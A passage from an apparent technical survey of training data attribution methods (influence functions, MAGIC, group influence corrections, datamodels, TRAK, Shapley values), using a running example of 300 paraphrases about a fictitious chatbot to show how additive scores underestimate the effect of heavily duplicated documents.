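Li and colleagues propose three causes, the first of which is poor approximation of the inverse Hessian. They argue that damping makes the inverse almost the same in every direction, which reduces the method to a dot product of gradients. Their argument holds only if the curvature is small compared with the damping, and this may not be true in the few directions that matter most. In tests by Grosse and colleagues, methods that corrected for curvature came closer to the PBRF than the dot product did.

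The second cause is uncertain convergence. As fine-tuning went on, the gradient-based methods had low and unstable accuracy, while the activation method kept working. This is consistent with the derivation of influence functions, which is valid only at a minimum of the loss. Saturation may also have contributed.

Finally, they argue that changes in parameters don't reliably reflect changes in behavior. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved the parameters by the same average distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model unsafe. This is weaker evidence against influence functions than it may seem. The formula multiplies the parameter change by the query gradient, so two changes of equal length can have very different scores if their directions differ.

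### Influence functions as the end of a training path

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, defend influence functions without assuming a single minimum. They begin with *unrolled differentiation*, which follows the actual steps of training and calculates how a change in one document's weight would have carried through them. For a model with one parameter, let g be the document's gradient, h the curvature and η the size of a training step. If r is the shift in the parameter per unit of weight taken away from the document, then, averaged over batches and up to a constant factor, each step updates it by

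$$r_{t+1} = (1 - \eta h)\, r_t + \eta g$$

The first term carries forward the earlier shift, reduced by curvature, and the second adds the effect of the current step. If g and h stay constant, r settles at g/h, where the reduction equals the addition. This is the gradient multiplied by the inverse curvature, as in the influence function.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a general version for networks with many minima. If the training steps shrink at a suitable rate and training approaches a local minimum quickly enough, the unrolled result converges to the influence function at whichever minimum the run reaches, plus a component in the flat directions. They replace the assumption of one minimum with a distribution of training runs, each with its own minimum. The theorem still requires long enough training.

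The recursion also shows how an early effect can disappear. If ηh is 0.01, a contribution shrinks to 37 percent of its original size after 100 steps and to 0.004 percent after 1,000. In a flat direction, where h is zero, it never shrinks. Influence functions leave out that component, so they could miss a lasting shift from a document that the model was trained on once, at the beginning. On a small regression task, the measurement hardly depended on the flat directions, and the correlation between influence functions and unrolled differentiation reached 90 percent late in training. It is not yet known whether large language models behave the same way.

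Mlodozeniec and colleagues also address the poor results against leave-one-out retraining, which they call "not broken, just noisy". Removing one document among many barely changes the distribution of trained models, so comparing single runs mostly measures random variation. They show on small problems that common methods can closely approximate the distribution after a removal. They also found training examples whose removal changed the spread of the results much more than it changed their average.

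That reply removes one objection to influence functions but leaves the problem of the 300 paraphrases. Averaging over enough runs would measure the leave-one-out effect accurately, but for a heavily duplicated fact that effect may be only 0.003 nats. The distributional view might instead help near a threshold, where removing some documents could change the share of runs in which the model learns the fact at all. An average would partly hide this change.

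### Following the whole training run

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that unrolled differentiation doesn't depend on convergence. The method can also account for the order of the data, but in its plain form it requires a lot of computation for long runs. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* introduces SOURCE, which reduces the computation by dividing training into segments and approximating the calculation within each one. This lets it distinguish between documents from different stages of training.

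*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), the method used in the study of Wikipedia advocacy, calculates the derivative exactly. It fixes the initial parameters and the order of the data, so the trained model depends only on the weight given to each document. It then works backward through every training step to find the derivative with respect to each weight. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), this takes about as much compute as training itself.

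To test the method, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1 percent of the training data, retrained, and compared the measured losses with the predictions. The rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. It was 0.97 for the language model Gemma-2B, which they fine-tuned on instructions, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

These results are excellent, but the test is very unlikely to reveal an error in the predicted effect of removing 300 paraphrases. A random 1 percent of the data contains three of them on average, and ten or more only about once in 900 draws. In the one-parameter model, adding scores predicts the effect of removing three paraphrases almost perfectly but underestimates the effect of removing all 300 by a factor of six. MAGIC uses the same Taylor step as an influence function, with a better slope. *Data Attribution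 via Sketched Metadifferentiation* presents this step as an advantage, because one slope calculation yields predictions for every subset. The step also means that the predicted effect of a group is always the sum of its members' scores.

Ilyas and Engstrom add the condition that training must be *smooth*, meaning that doubling a small change in a document's weight roughly doubles the effect. They note that many standard training procedures are not smooth, although developers can often modify them to be. If learning a fact involves a sudden transition, this condition may fail for the very fact an investigator is trying to trace.

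*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of removing one example from a single training step. Existing methods assumed a simpler optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes) than developers normally use. For GPT-2, correcting this assumption raised the rank correlation with retraining from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84. For Llama 3.2-1B, the corrected method reached 0.67 at the lowest learning rate but only 0.28 at the highest.

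Most of the remaining error came from the first-order approximation. This error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the example and the end of training. Scores are therefore likely to be less reliable for the first paraphrases a model sees than for the last, although the first may have done more to teach the model the fact.

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied MAGIC to small language models learning arithmetic from scratch. The quantity that MAGIC carries backward grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent per step. Compounded over the full run of 30,518 steps, that would be a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, and 44.7 percent of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Limiting the growth gave finite scores, but their correlation with retraining results was only 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs, close to chance.

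Over four windows of 100 steps in a larger model, the correlation was at least 0.99 in three and at least 0.86 in the fourth. Even there, the ranking of individual blocks of text did not carry over to runs with a different random seed, batch size or optimizer, and the correlation between two rankings of the same blocks was at most 0.09. The pattern for whole families of data, such as worked examples or code, did recur across runs.

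Lee and colleagues also deleted entire families from a later stretch of training. The model solved none of 200 test problems when they deleted the worked examples, which made up an eighth of the blocks, but solved 148 when they deleted as many random blocks instead. Yet the average score of a worked example in the short windows was near zero, because worked examples were heavily overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5 percent of blocks, and their positive and negative scores largely canceled. The deletion covered more training than the scores did, so the two aren't exactly comparable. Worked examples were also the only family in the format of the test, so part of the drop may come from the model not having learned that format. The share of extreme scores was more informative than the average, because it ranked the four families in the same order as the damage from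 deleting them.

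## Estimating the influence of a group of documents

The average score of the worked examples did not show how much deleting all of them would matter. Someone who suspects a particular group, such as the 300 descriptions of Pangolin, needs to estimate the effect of removing the whole group at once. If retraining without the group takes too much compute, the usual substitute is the additive group score.

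### Why the first-order estimate is a sum

The derivation of the influence function carries over to a group S. If each document i in the group gets its own small extra weight εᵢ, the first-order change in the measurement is the sum of εᵢI(zᵢ). Removal sets every εᵢ to −1/N, so

$$\Delta(S) \approx -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i \in S} I(z_i)$$

Overlap between two documents would appear in a term containing the product εᵢεⱼ. A first-order calculation drops all such terms, so it treats 300 paraphrases the same as 300 unrelated documents.

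### Sums can rank groups well and still get their size wrong

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested these sums on logistic regression, a simple model whose loss has a single minimum. They used five data sets with 1,800 to 55,000 training examples, covering hospital readmissions, spam, photographs of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and sentences about chemicals and diseases. From each data set they formed 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25 and 25 percent of the training data.

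Most of the groups were chosen to make the sums fail. Some consisted of examples with similar features or gradients, some of examples from a single class, and some of examples with a strong influence on the same test example. Even so, the rank correlation between the predicted effects and the effects after retraining was between 0.89 and 0.99. The predicted sizes were often far off, usually too small, except for groups whose removal lowered the loss on the test example.

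The sums also worked fairly well on groups that Koh and colleagues did not construct. In a set of 392,702 sentence pairs, they treated each crowdworker's contributions as a group and found rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.86. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict the group's influence, so the sums did not just reflect group size. An additive score may be good enough if the goal is only to find which of several known groups matters most.

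To explain the errors, Koh and colleagues compare the sum with a *Newton step*, which was close to the retraining result in most of their tests. Let g_S be the sum of the gradients of the documents in the group and H_S the sum of their Hessians. The two estimates of the parameter shift after removal are

$$\delta_{\text{sum}} = \frac{1}{N} H^{-1} g_S, \qquad \delta_{\text{Newton}} = \frac{1}{N} \left( H - \frac{1}{N} H_S \right)^{-1} g_S$$

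The Newton step subtracts the group's contribution to the curvature. In the invented model with one parameter, the 300 paraphrases supply five sixths of the curvature. Removing them leaves one sixth, so the predicted drop is six times the additive score of 0.84, or 5.0 nats. This is exactly right, but only because the remaining penalty is quadratic. If only 270 paraphrases are removed, the Newton step predicts a drop of 3.0 nats, while the true drop is 1.9.

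For a group of identical copies, the Newton step multiplies the sum by 1/(1 − s), where s is roughly the share of the curvature that the copies supply in their own direction. The sums still rank groups correctly if s is similar for all of them, but may not if s varies. Suppose another group has a sum of 2 and supplies only a tenth of the curvature in its direction. The sum ranks this group above the paraphrases, but the Newton step estimates its influence at 2.2 nats and that of the paraphrases at 5.0.

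Koh and colleagues built one artificial data set in which this happens and another in which the sum and the Newton step have opposite signs. They conclude that the high correlations must come from properties of real data sets that their theory doesn't explain. The share s is large when few of the remaining examples constrain the model in the same direction as the group, which is likely for descriptions of a fictitious chatbot.

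### Two examples that mask each other

An investigator often has to choose the group as well as estimate its effect. Finding the k examples whose joint removal changes a prediction the most is called *most influential subset selection*. The usual shortcut is to take the k examples with the highest individual scores, which works if the effects are additive. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove that this shortcut can fail even in linear regression with exact leave-one-out effects.

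This example uses six invented data points. The model is a straight line through the origin, y = βx, whose slope β is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x². Two identical points, the twins, lie at x = 3, y = 4. An outlier lies at x = 1, y = 7, and the other three points all lie at x = 1, y = −3. The slope is 22/22, or 1. The goal is to lower the slope as much as possible by removing two points.

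| Points removed | Slope afterward | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| One twin | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| The outlier | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| The outlier and one twin | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Both twins | −0.50 | 1.50 |

The outlier has the largest individual effect, so a ranking picks it together with one of the twins. Removing both twins has twice the effect of that pair, and more than three times the sum of the twins' own effects. Each twin *masks* the other, because the one that stays keeps the line in place. An exact formula given by Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, makes the cause visible:

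$$\hat\beta - \hat\beta_{-S} = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} x_i r_i}{\sum_{i \notin S} x_i^2}$$

Here rᵢ is the vertical distance from the original line to point i. The numerator is a sum to which each twin adds 3 and the outlier adds 6. But the denominator includes only the points that remain, so it falls from 22 to 13 without one twin and to 4 without both.

Hu and colleagues use the term *amplification* for cases where the effect of removing a group of examples exceeds the sum of their leave-one-out effects. For c copies of an example in linear regression, it exceeds the sum by a factor of (1 − h)/(1 − ch), where h is the *leverage* of one copy, a measure of how strongly the fitted model depends on it. If 300 copies have a combined leverage of 0.99, the sum of their leave-one-out effects is about 100 times too small. The opposite problem is *cancellation*, in which two examples each have a positive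 effect but removing both changes the prediction less than removing one of them alone.

One remedy is to remove the most influential example, refit the model, recalculate all the scores and repeat. In tests by Hu and colleagues, this *adaptive greedy* method found groups with more influence than a single ranking did, in regression and in a small neural network that recognizes digits. They also prove that it solves a two-example case of cancellation, provided the best pair contains the single most influential example. It doesn't help with the twins, because it removes the outlier first, then a twin, and can't put the outlier back.

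Konrad and Kuschnig's algorithm avoids this for problems with a formula like the one above. It gives each point the score xᵢrᵢ + ηxᵢ², starting with η = 0, and selects the k points with the highest scores. It then sets η to the drop that this group would produce and repeats the ranking. With the six points, the first pass selects the outlier and a twin, with a drop of 0.75. In the second pass, each twin scores 9.75 and the outlier scores 6.75, so the algorithm selects both twins. A third pass selects the same pair.

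The result is provably the best group of its size, and the calculation took less than 0.2 seconds for a million observations. Konrad and Kuschnig applied it to seven trials of microcredit programs. In the Mongolian trial, the adaptive greedy method made a choice that it could not revise and found weaker groups from then on. The algorithm requires the effect to be a ratio of two sums, as a single regression coefficient is, so it does not work for the log-probability of a German reply, which does not have this form.

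### Adding a second-order term

One can get part of the benefit of the Newton step without computing a new inverse for each group. The inverse in that step expands into a series:

$$\left( H - \frac{1}{N} H_S \right)^{-1} = H^{-1} + \frac{1}{N} H^{-1} H_S H^{-1} + \dots$$

The additive group score keeps only H⁻¹. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, keep the next term too. Leaving out factors that are close to 1 for small groups, their estimate of the parameter shift is

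$$\delta \approx \frac{1}{N} H^{-1} g_S + \frac{1}{N^2} H^{-1} H_S H^{-1} g_S$$

The added term, when multiplied out, combines the curvature of each document in the group with the gradient of every other document. It requires the same gradients and Hessian as an ordinary influence function.

In logistic regression on handwritten digits, the correction helped most with large groups. When Basu and colleagues removed more than 36 percent of the training data, the corrected estimate's correlation with the retraining results was almost always over 40 percent better than the sum's. For groups from a single class, it was at least 15 percent better at every size. But for a neural network with two hidden layers, neither the sum nor the corrected estimate correlated significantly with the retraining results, and both were too small. This failure qualifies the encouraging findings of Koh and colleagues,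 who left open whether their correlations would hold for neural networks.

The series converges slowly when a group supplies most of the curvature. In the one-parameter model, each term is five sixths of the one before. Adding the second-order term raises the predicted drop from 0.84 to 1.5 nats, and the sum reaches 90 percent of the true drop of 5.0 nats after 13 terms.

### An interaction term from the query

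Heo and colleagues place the correction elsewhere. They keep the additive estimate of how the parameters shift, but they calculate more accurately how the measurement f responds to that shift. With uᵢ = H⁻¹∇L(zᵢ) for the shift due to document i, u_S for the sum of these shifts over the group, and H_f for the Hessian of f, their estimate is

$$\Delta(S) \approx \frac{1}{N} \nabla f^{\top} u_S + \frac{1}{2N^2}\, u_S^{\top} H_f\, u_S$$

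The added term is a sum over all pairs of documents in the group. If f is the loss on the query, a pair usually contributes a positive amount when its documents push the parameters in similar directions. The predicted harm from removing similar documents therefore grows faster than the number removed, which the additive score can't reproduce.

Heo and colleagues tested the estimate on six combinations of data set and model, from logistic regression to ResNet-9, an image classifier. They chose groups of similar examples. The interaction term improved the rank correlation with retraining in all six, by up to 0.67, including cases where the additive score's correlation was near zero. Adding the second-order term from Basu and colleagues gave unstable results. Heo and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a neural network's trained parameters may not change smoothly as the weight of a group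 changes.

They also used the interaction term to choose training data for Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven tasks, they selected 13,534 examples one at a time from about 270,000 instruction examples, then fine-tuned the model on them. Here the examples are being added, so the term counts against a candidate that resembles those already chosen.

| Selection method | Average score on seven tasks |
|---|---|
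| Additive influence scores | 57.3 |
| Random selection | 63.0 |
| With the interaction term | 66.9 |

The gain over additive scores is large, and additive scores did worse than chance on six of the seven tasks. On grade-school arithmetic, though, two methods that picked examples with similar text representations did better than the interaction term. The experiment also addresses a different problem from the Pangolin investigator's. Someone choosing training data wants to avoid 300 versions of the same statement, while the investigator wants to find them all. She would need the formula for removal, in which similarity counts in a document's favor. Heo and colleagues did not test that formula as a way of selecting documents to remove.

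Even with the interaction term, the formula relies on the additive parameter shift, which is a serious limitation for a heavily duplicated fact. In the one-parameter model, the log-probability of a German reply rises linearly with θ, so H_f is zero and the estimate stays at 0.84 nats. Suppose instead that the reply is a single token with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Removing all 300 paraphrases then lowers its log-probability by 0.69 nats, but the additive score is only 0.0056, and the interaction term raises it to just 0.0079. Using the correct shift of 5 instead of 0.84 would give 0.12, which is still much too small because the curvature of f changes with θ.

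### What pairs can't show about 300 paraphrases

More accurate pairwise terms would not solve the problem either. On the first of the two invented curves, each paraphrase closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, so removing two paraphrases has slightly more than twice the effect of removing one. An investigator who knew the exact effect of removing any one or any two of the 300 paraphrases could add this small excess for all 44,850 pairs to the individual effects, which gives a group effect of 0.0028. The true value is almost 1, so this estimate is about 360 times too small, compared with 2,000 times for the sum of the individual effects alone.

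Removing any two paraphrases leaves 298 others in place. Their joint removal shows that the two overlap, but it gives almost no information about a model that has seen no description at all. To reach 90 percent of the group effect on this curve, the investigator would need the joint effects of groups of up to 14 paraphrases.

Starting from an empty set is no better. Each paraphrase then has a large effect, and each pair overlaps a little. Extrapolating from these individual effects and pairwise overlaps to 300 paraphrases gives an effect of −38, which would wrongly imply that the descriptions made German replies far less likely.

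Pairwise terms are more useful for small groups, or for large groups that contribute only a modest share of the curvature. They may also help identify which documents belong together, even when they can't measure the group's total effect.

### Scores for a whole set

Two other methods have formulas that are not limited to pairs. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* measures how much more uncertain a prediction becomes when a set is missing. The method replaces the trained network with a simpler statistical model, a Gaussian process, which it builds from the gradients of the network's outputs. If v is the variance of the prediction for the query, the score of a set S is

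$$\text{information loss}(S) = \frac{1}{2} \ln \frac{v_{D \setminus S}}{v_D}$$

Suppose 300 paraphrases act as repeated measurements of a single quantity, each with a noise variance equal to the model's variance without them. Together, the paraphrases reduce the model's variance by a factor of 301. Removing one loses 0.0017 nats of information and removing all 300 loses 2.85, while the individual losses add up to only 0.50. The formula therefore accounts for substitution among any number of documents. However, its nats measure uncertainty, not a change in log-probability. The score also has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish documents that made a German reply more likely from those that made it less likely.

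One experiment comes fairly close to a search for paraphrases. The experimenters put a small pattern in the corner of 1 percent of the CIFAR-10 images, 50 for each class, and gave these images a wrong label. They then looked for the training images that had caused the network to misclassify a new image with the pattern. Selecting images one by one for their information loss recovered all 50 in the top 50, while an influence function with the EK-FAC approximation recovered 6 percent of them.

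The treatment of groups may not have made the difference, because ranking images by the similarity of the network's internal activations recovered 98.5 percent without considering groups. Saturation is another possible explanation, because the Bayesian score uses gradients of the network's raw outputs, not of the loss.

The evidence from text is weaker. The experimenters used BERT, an older language model, on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They removed the documents that each method selected for a query, retrained the model, and checked whether its answer became wrong. The influence function did best when they removed few documents, and the Bayesian score did about as well when they removed more.

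A second approach is to learn from examples how the members of a group combine. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, introduce AirRep, which turns each text into a vector, or *embedding*. Let sᵢ be the dot product of the embeddings of the query and training document i. The score of a set is a weighted average:

$$\text{score}(S) = \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i s_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{|s_i|}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{|s_j|}}$$

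Documents with a strong connection to the query get most of the weight. To train the embeddings, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples each and recorded the loss on other examples. They then adjusted the embeddings until the scores ranked the subsets in nearly the same order as the losses did.

Unlike a sum, a weighted average can level off as the number of paraphrases in a set grows. Suppose a set has 1,000 documents, and s is 5 for every paraphrase and 0 for every other document. The set's score is 0.65 with one paraphrase, 3.0 with ten and 4.9 with 300. This example doesn't show whether the trained embeddings produce such a curve for real paraphrases. The training subsets were random 1 percent samples, so, as in the test of MAGIC, they would rarely contain more than a few of 300 paraphrases.

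Sun and colleagues tested AirRep on new random subsets from four collections of instructions and conversations. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses averaged 0.26, compared with 0.18 for the best gradient-based method. Replacing the learned weights with a plain average lowered AirRep's correlation to 0.20, so how the method combines documents accounts for much of its advantage. Hu and colleagues criticize such tests because the standard version assumes that effects are additive, and a method may do well just by sharing that assumption. AirRep's scores are not sums, so its advantage can't come from additivity alone.

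Grouping can also save computation. In small and medium-sized experiments, *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) reports accuracy similar to that of attribution to individual examples, with less computation. Its argument is that tasks such as pruning a data set don't need a score for every example. The paper leaves a formal analysis of the accuracy lost through grouping to future work. With an ordinary influence function, the gradient of a group's total loss is the sum of its members' gradients, so one calculation for the whole group gives the same score as adding up the members' scores. Grouping therefore doesn't change how an ordinary influence function handles substitution.

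### No test yet on hundreds of paraphrases

None of these experiments estimated the effect of several hundred paraphrases on a language model and compared the estimate with the result of retraining. The table lists the closest test for each correction and the resources it requires.

| Method | Cost beyond ordinary influence scores | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | One more product of a Hessian and a vector for each group | Groups of digit images removed from a small neural network |
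| Heo and colleagues | In selection, one dot product per candidate at each step, or about 3.7 billion per task for Llama | Groups of similar examples removed from models up to ResNet-9; no removal test on a language model |
| *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* | Similar to influence functions for the pass over the training data, then a search for each document selected | 50 altered images with the same pattern |
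| Sun and colleagues | Many fine-tuning runs at the start; cheaper overall than a gradient-based method beyond about 475,000 examples | Random subsets of instruction data for Qwen2.5 models |

The missing test would not take much compute. Berglund and colleagues have already fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with all 300 descriptions of Pangolin and with none. Further runs without 30, 150 or 270 of them, each repeated with several random seeds, would show how the log-probability of a German reply falls as the group shrinks. Investigators could then compare every estimate in this section with the resulting curve. If a method predicted only the first part of the curve correctly, they could rely on it for small removals but not for the whole group.

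## Datamodels fitted to models trained on random subsets

Retraining without 30, 150 or 270 descriptions of Pangolin would show how a German reply depends on one known group of documents. An experimenter can study every document in a training set in much the same way by leaving out a different random selection each time she retrains. She then fits a *datamodel* to the results. This is a simple function, usually linear, that predicts a model's output from which documents were in its training set. Fitting it doesn't require gradients or a Hessian, or assume that training converged.

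### The procedure

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, introduced the method for image classifiers. For a language model and one query, the steps would be:

1. Draw a random subset containing a fixed fraction α of the training documents.
2. Train a model on that subset.
3. Record the query's measurement, such as the log-probability of a German reply.
4. Repeat this m times with new subsets.
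5. Fit a linear regression that predicts the measurement from the documents present.

Let zᵢ be 1 if document i is in the subset and 0 if it isn't. The datamodel predicts w₀ + Σwᵢzᵢ, and the regression chooses the weights that minimize

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{s=1}^{m} \left( w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i^{(s)} - f_s \right)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

where f_s is the measurement in run s. The weight wᵢ serves as the document's score, and the predicted drop from removing a group is the sum of its weights.

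The last term pushes small weights to exactly zero, on the assumption that a query depends on relatively few documents. Without this term, a datamodel fitted to 300,000 image classifiers predicted new results less well than one fitted to 10,000 with the best value of λ. But the assumption may be wrong for an out-of-context effect, and the term could erase 300 small weights that together explain the reply.

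Ilyas and colleagues recorded the classifier's margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. Recording only whether the answer was right would have discarded information about the model's confidence. The same trained models can be reused for any number of queries, since each new query only requires measuring the models' margins on it and fitting another regression.

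Meeus and colleagues used a closely related method when they compared average losses over random halves of their data. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, with random halves and very many runs, these differences in averages are rescaled versions of the weights from a regression without the penalty.

### How well it worked on images

In the original experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Each classifier took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor. Across two image collections and several sampling fractions, they trained about four million networks.

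The predictions for new random subsets correlated above 0.99 with the average output of 100 classifiers trained on each subset. A harder test removed chosen images from the full training set, such as those with the largest weights or influence scores. For removals of 10 to 1,280 images, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.98.

Datamodels also identified small groups of training images that predictions depended on. For a fifth of the test images, removing fewer than 40 training images chosen using datamodels was enough to make classifiers misclassify the test image. With the best alternative method, it took more than 600. Ilyas and colleagues say they have very little justification for why a linear function should work so well.

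These results are encouraging for groups, but 1,280 photographs that resemble a test image in various ways probably overlap much less than 300 statements of one fact. Ilyas and colleagues expect a datamodel to miss a group whose members overlap heavily. If the test image shows a plane against a blue sky and every subset contains plenty of similar pictures, the model's output hardly varies between subsets, so the datamodel gives each picture almost no weight.

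"Datamodels: Predicting Predictions from Training Data" suggests using smaller subsets, which sometimes lack most of a group of similar images. In one of its examples, a datamodel fitted to models trained on random tenths of CIFAR-10 gave its largest weights to near-duplicates of the test image, which the datamodel for random halves had missed. Larger subsets did better in other cases. A prediction that depends on just a few images is hard to trace with small subsets, because those images are nearly always missing.

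### How many runs it takes to detect one paraphrase

The first curve of the worked example, F(k) = 1 − e^(−k/30), shows how far smaller subsets can help. If every other paraphrase is present with probability α, the average effect of adding one paraphrase is

$$\bar{g}(\alpha) = q\,(1 - \alpha q)^{299}, \qquad q = 1 - e^{-1/30} \approx 0.033$$

With random halves this is 0.00023, and with random tenths it is 0.012. Suppose that chance moves the result by 0.1 from run to run, and that the experimenter wants the estimated effect to be three standard errors from zero. She then needs

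$$m = \frac{9 \times 0.1^2}{\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\bar{g}(\alpha)^2}$$

runs. The table gives the result for both of the invented curves.

| What the experimenter samples | Runs needed, first curve | Runs needed, S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| Single documents, half of them present | 6.6 million | 25,000 |
| Single documents, a tenth of them present | 6,600 | 700,000 |
| All 300 paraphrases as one block | 2 | 2 |

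Random subsets therefore don't solve the problem of redundancy by themselves. On the first curve, smaller subsets reduce the number of runs needed a thousandfold, but even the best fraction, about 5 percent, takes 4,700 runs. On the S-shaped curve, smaller subsets make the problem worse, because 30 paraphrases are too few for another one to matter. An experimenter who doesn't know the curve would have to try several fractions.

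These numbers are also optimistic for a search, because about 13,500 of ten million unrelated documents would exceed three standard errors by chance. Variation in the number of other paraphrases also adds some noise.

Treating the 300 paraphrases as a block, so that each run includes all or none of them, avoids the problem. The effect is then almost 1 on both curves, and the difference between one run with the block and one without it is about seven standard errors. A few runs would also show how much the results vary by chance. If each run took an hour on one processor, these few runs would take an afternoon, while 6.6 million runs would take about 750 years.

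Grouping the paraphrases into blocks still helps a great deal even if no block contains all of them. If the experimenter splits them into ten blocks of 30 and includes each block with probability one half, detecting one block takes about 840 runs on the first curve. Someone who already has runs on random subsets can instead regress the measurement on the number of paraphrases in each subset. That takes about 22,000 runs if each subset is a random half of the data, but only 22 if each is a random tenth, because the number of paraphrases then varies enough to change the result.

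The unit of sampling therefore matters more than the fraction sampled. An experimenter who suspects a particular group of documents should include or exclude the whole group together. If she isn't sure which documents belong to it, she should sample in large blocks and use several sampling fractions.

### A good fit can hide a large group effect

A datamodel can predict outcomes for new random subsets almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about the effect of a group of documents. Any function of which documents are present can be written as a constant plus terms for single documents, pairs, triples and so on. For random halves, one can choose these terms to be uncorrelated, so that the variance of the outcome splits into a share from single documents, a share from pairs, and so on. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi et al., 2022) applies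 this decomposition, a form of harmonic analysis, to datamodels and shows that the weights of the best linear datamodel correspond to the single-document terms.

On the first curve, those terms account for 96 percent of the variance that the paraphrases cause across random halves. Yet the weights add up to only 0.07, while removing all 300 paraphrases has an effect of almost 1. A random half nearly always contains between 125 and 175 paraphrases, and the curve is nearly straight over that range. With random tenths, the linear fit accounts for over 98 percent of the variance, and the weights add up to 3.7. Both datamodels are accurate for the subsets they were fitted to, but neither correctly predicts what happens when no paraphrases remain.

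The same weakness affects the most common test of attribution methods, the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS). For a query, the experimenter draws subsets S₁ to S_M, trains a model on each, and calculates

$$\text{LDS} = \text{rank correlation between } f(\theta_{S_j}) \text{ and } \sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i$$

over all the subsets, where τᵢ is the method's score for document i. A score of 1 means that adding up scores puts the subsets in exactly the right order.

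When a fact has 300 paraphrases and each subset is a random half of the training data, the paraphrases' contribution on the first curve varies by only about 0.002 between subsets, far less than the chance variation of 0.1. A method could score every paraphrase at zero and its LDS would hardly change, so a high LDS is not evidence that a method can detect a heavily duplicated fact.

The LDS also tests only sums of scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that fits the harder Pangolin test. Suppose two documents say who makes Pangolin, two say that it speaks German, and the model needs one of each. The four documents are equally important, so a fair method gives them equal scores, and every pair has the same sum. Four of the six possible pairs work and two don't, but the predictions are the same for all six, so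 the LDS for pairs is undefined.

### TRAK

*TRAK* (2023) describes datamodels as an "oracle" of sorts for the LDS and aims to get similar scores from far fewer models. It replaces the network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters, so that each document's gradient acts as a list of features in a simple regression. It then compresses these gradients with a random projection, estimates the effect of leaving out each document, and averages over several trained models. For one model, the score is essentially

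$$\tau_i = \phi_q^{\top} (\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1} \phi_i \,(1 - p_i)$$

where φ_q and φᵢ are the compressed gradients for the query and document i, the rows of Φ are the gradients of all training documents, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the correct output for document i.

The experiments used versions of TRAK with 20 and 100 models, and using several checkpoints from one run or models that haven't finished training reduces the compute further. TRAK saves compute by returning to gradients and a leave-one-out estimate, so it also has their problems. If 300 paraphrases have the same gradient and no other document shares its direction, the matrix ΦᵀΦ counts that direction 300 times. Each paraphrase then gets 1/300 of the score a lone document would get, and saturation shrinks that score further through the factor 1 − pᵢ. This may help explain why TRAK's recall fell so steeply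 in the tests by Yu and colleagues as more documents stated each fact.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyzes TRAK's approximations mathematically. The leave-one-out step adds negligible error. Linearization adds substantial error but preserves the distinction between highly influential and uninfluential examples, though too much compression can destroy that distinction. The proofs cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes many large networks. They are also of little help with the 300 paraphrases, since each is uninfluential by itself.

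### Shapley and Banzhaf values

Leaving out one document from the full training set and adding one to a random half are two points on the same curve. Heidari and colleagues make this explicit. Let g(t) be the average effect of adding a document when each of the others is present with probability t. Then g(1) is the document's leave-one-out effect. Its *Banzhaf value*, the average over all subsets of the other documents, is g(½). Its *Shapley value* averages over subset sizes as well:

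$$\text{Shapley value} = \int_0^1 g(t)\,dt$$

The Shapley value can also be defined by adding the documents one at a time in random order and averaging the change when the document in question is added. The changes along any one order add up to the whole effect of the training set, so the Shapley values do too. If the 300 paraphrases don't interact with other documents, their Shapley values add up to the true group effect. Each paraphrase then has a value of about 0.0033 on either of the invented curves. On the first curve, by comparison, its Banzhaf value is 0.00023 and its leave-one-out effect is 0.0000015.

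Shapley values therefore give the correct total, which leave-one-out effects can't. The ranking is still wrong, because any unrelated document with a value of 0.01 ranks above every paraphrase. Shapley values also predict the effect of partial removals poorly. The values of 270 of the 300 paraphrases add up to 0.9, but on the first curve, removing them lowers the effect by only 0.37.

Estimating Shapley values requires training models on very small subsets. On the first curve, half of a paraphrase's Shapley value comes from subsets with less than 7 percent of the documents. A language model trained from scratch on so little text may be too weak to show the behavior.

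### Redundancy as a simple kind of interaction

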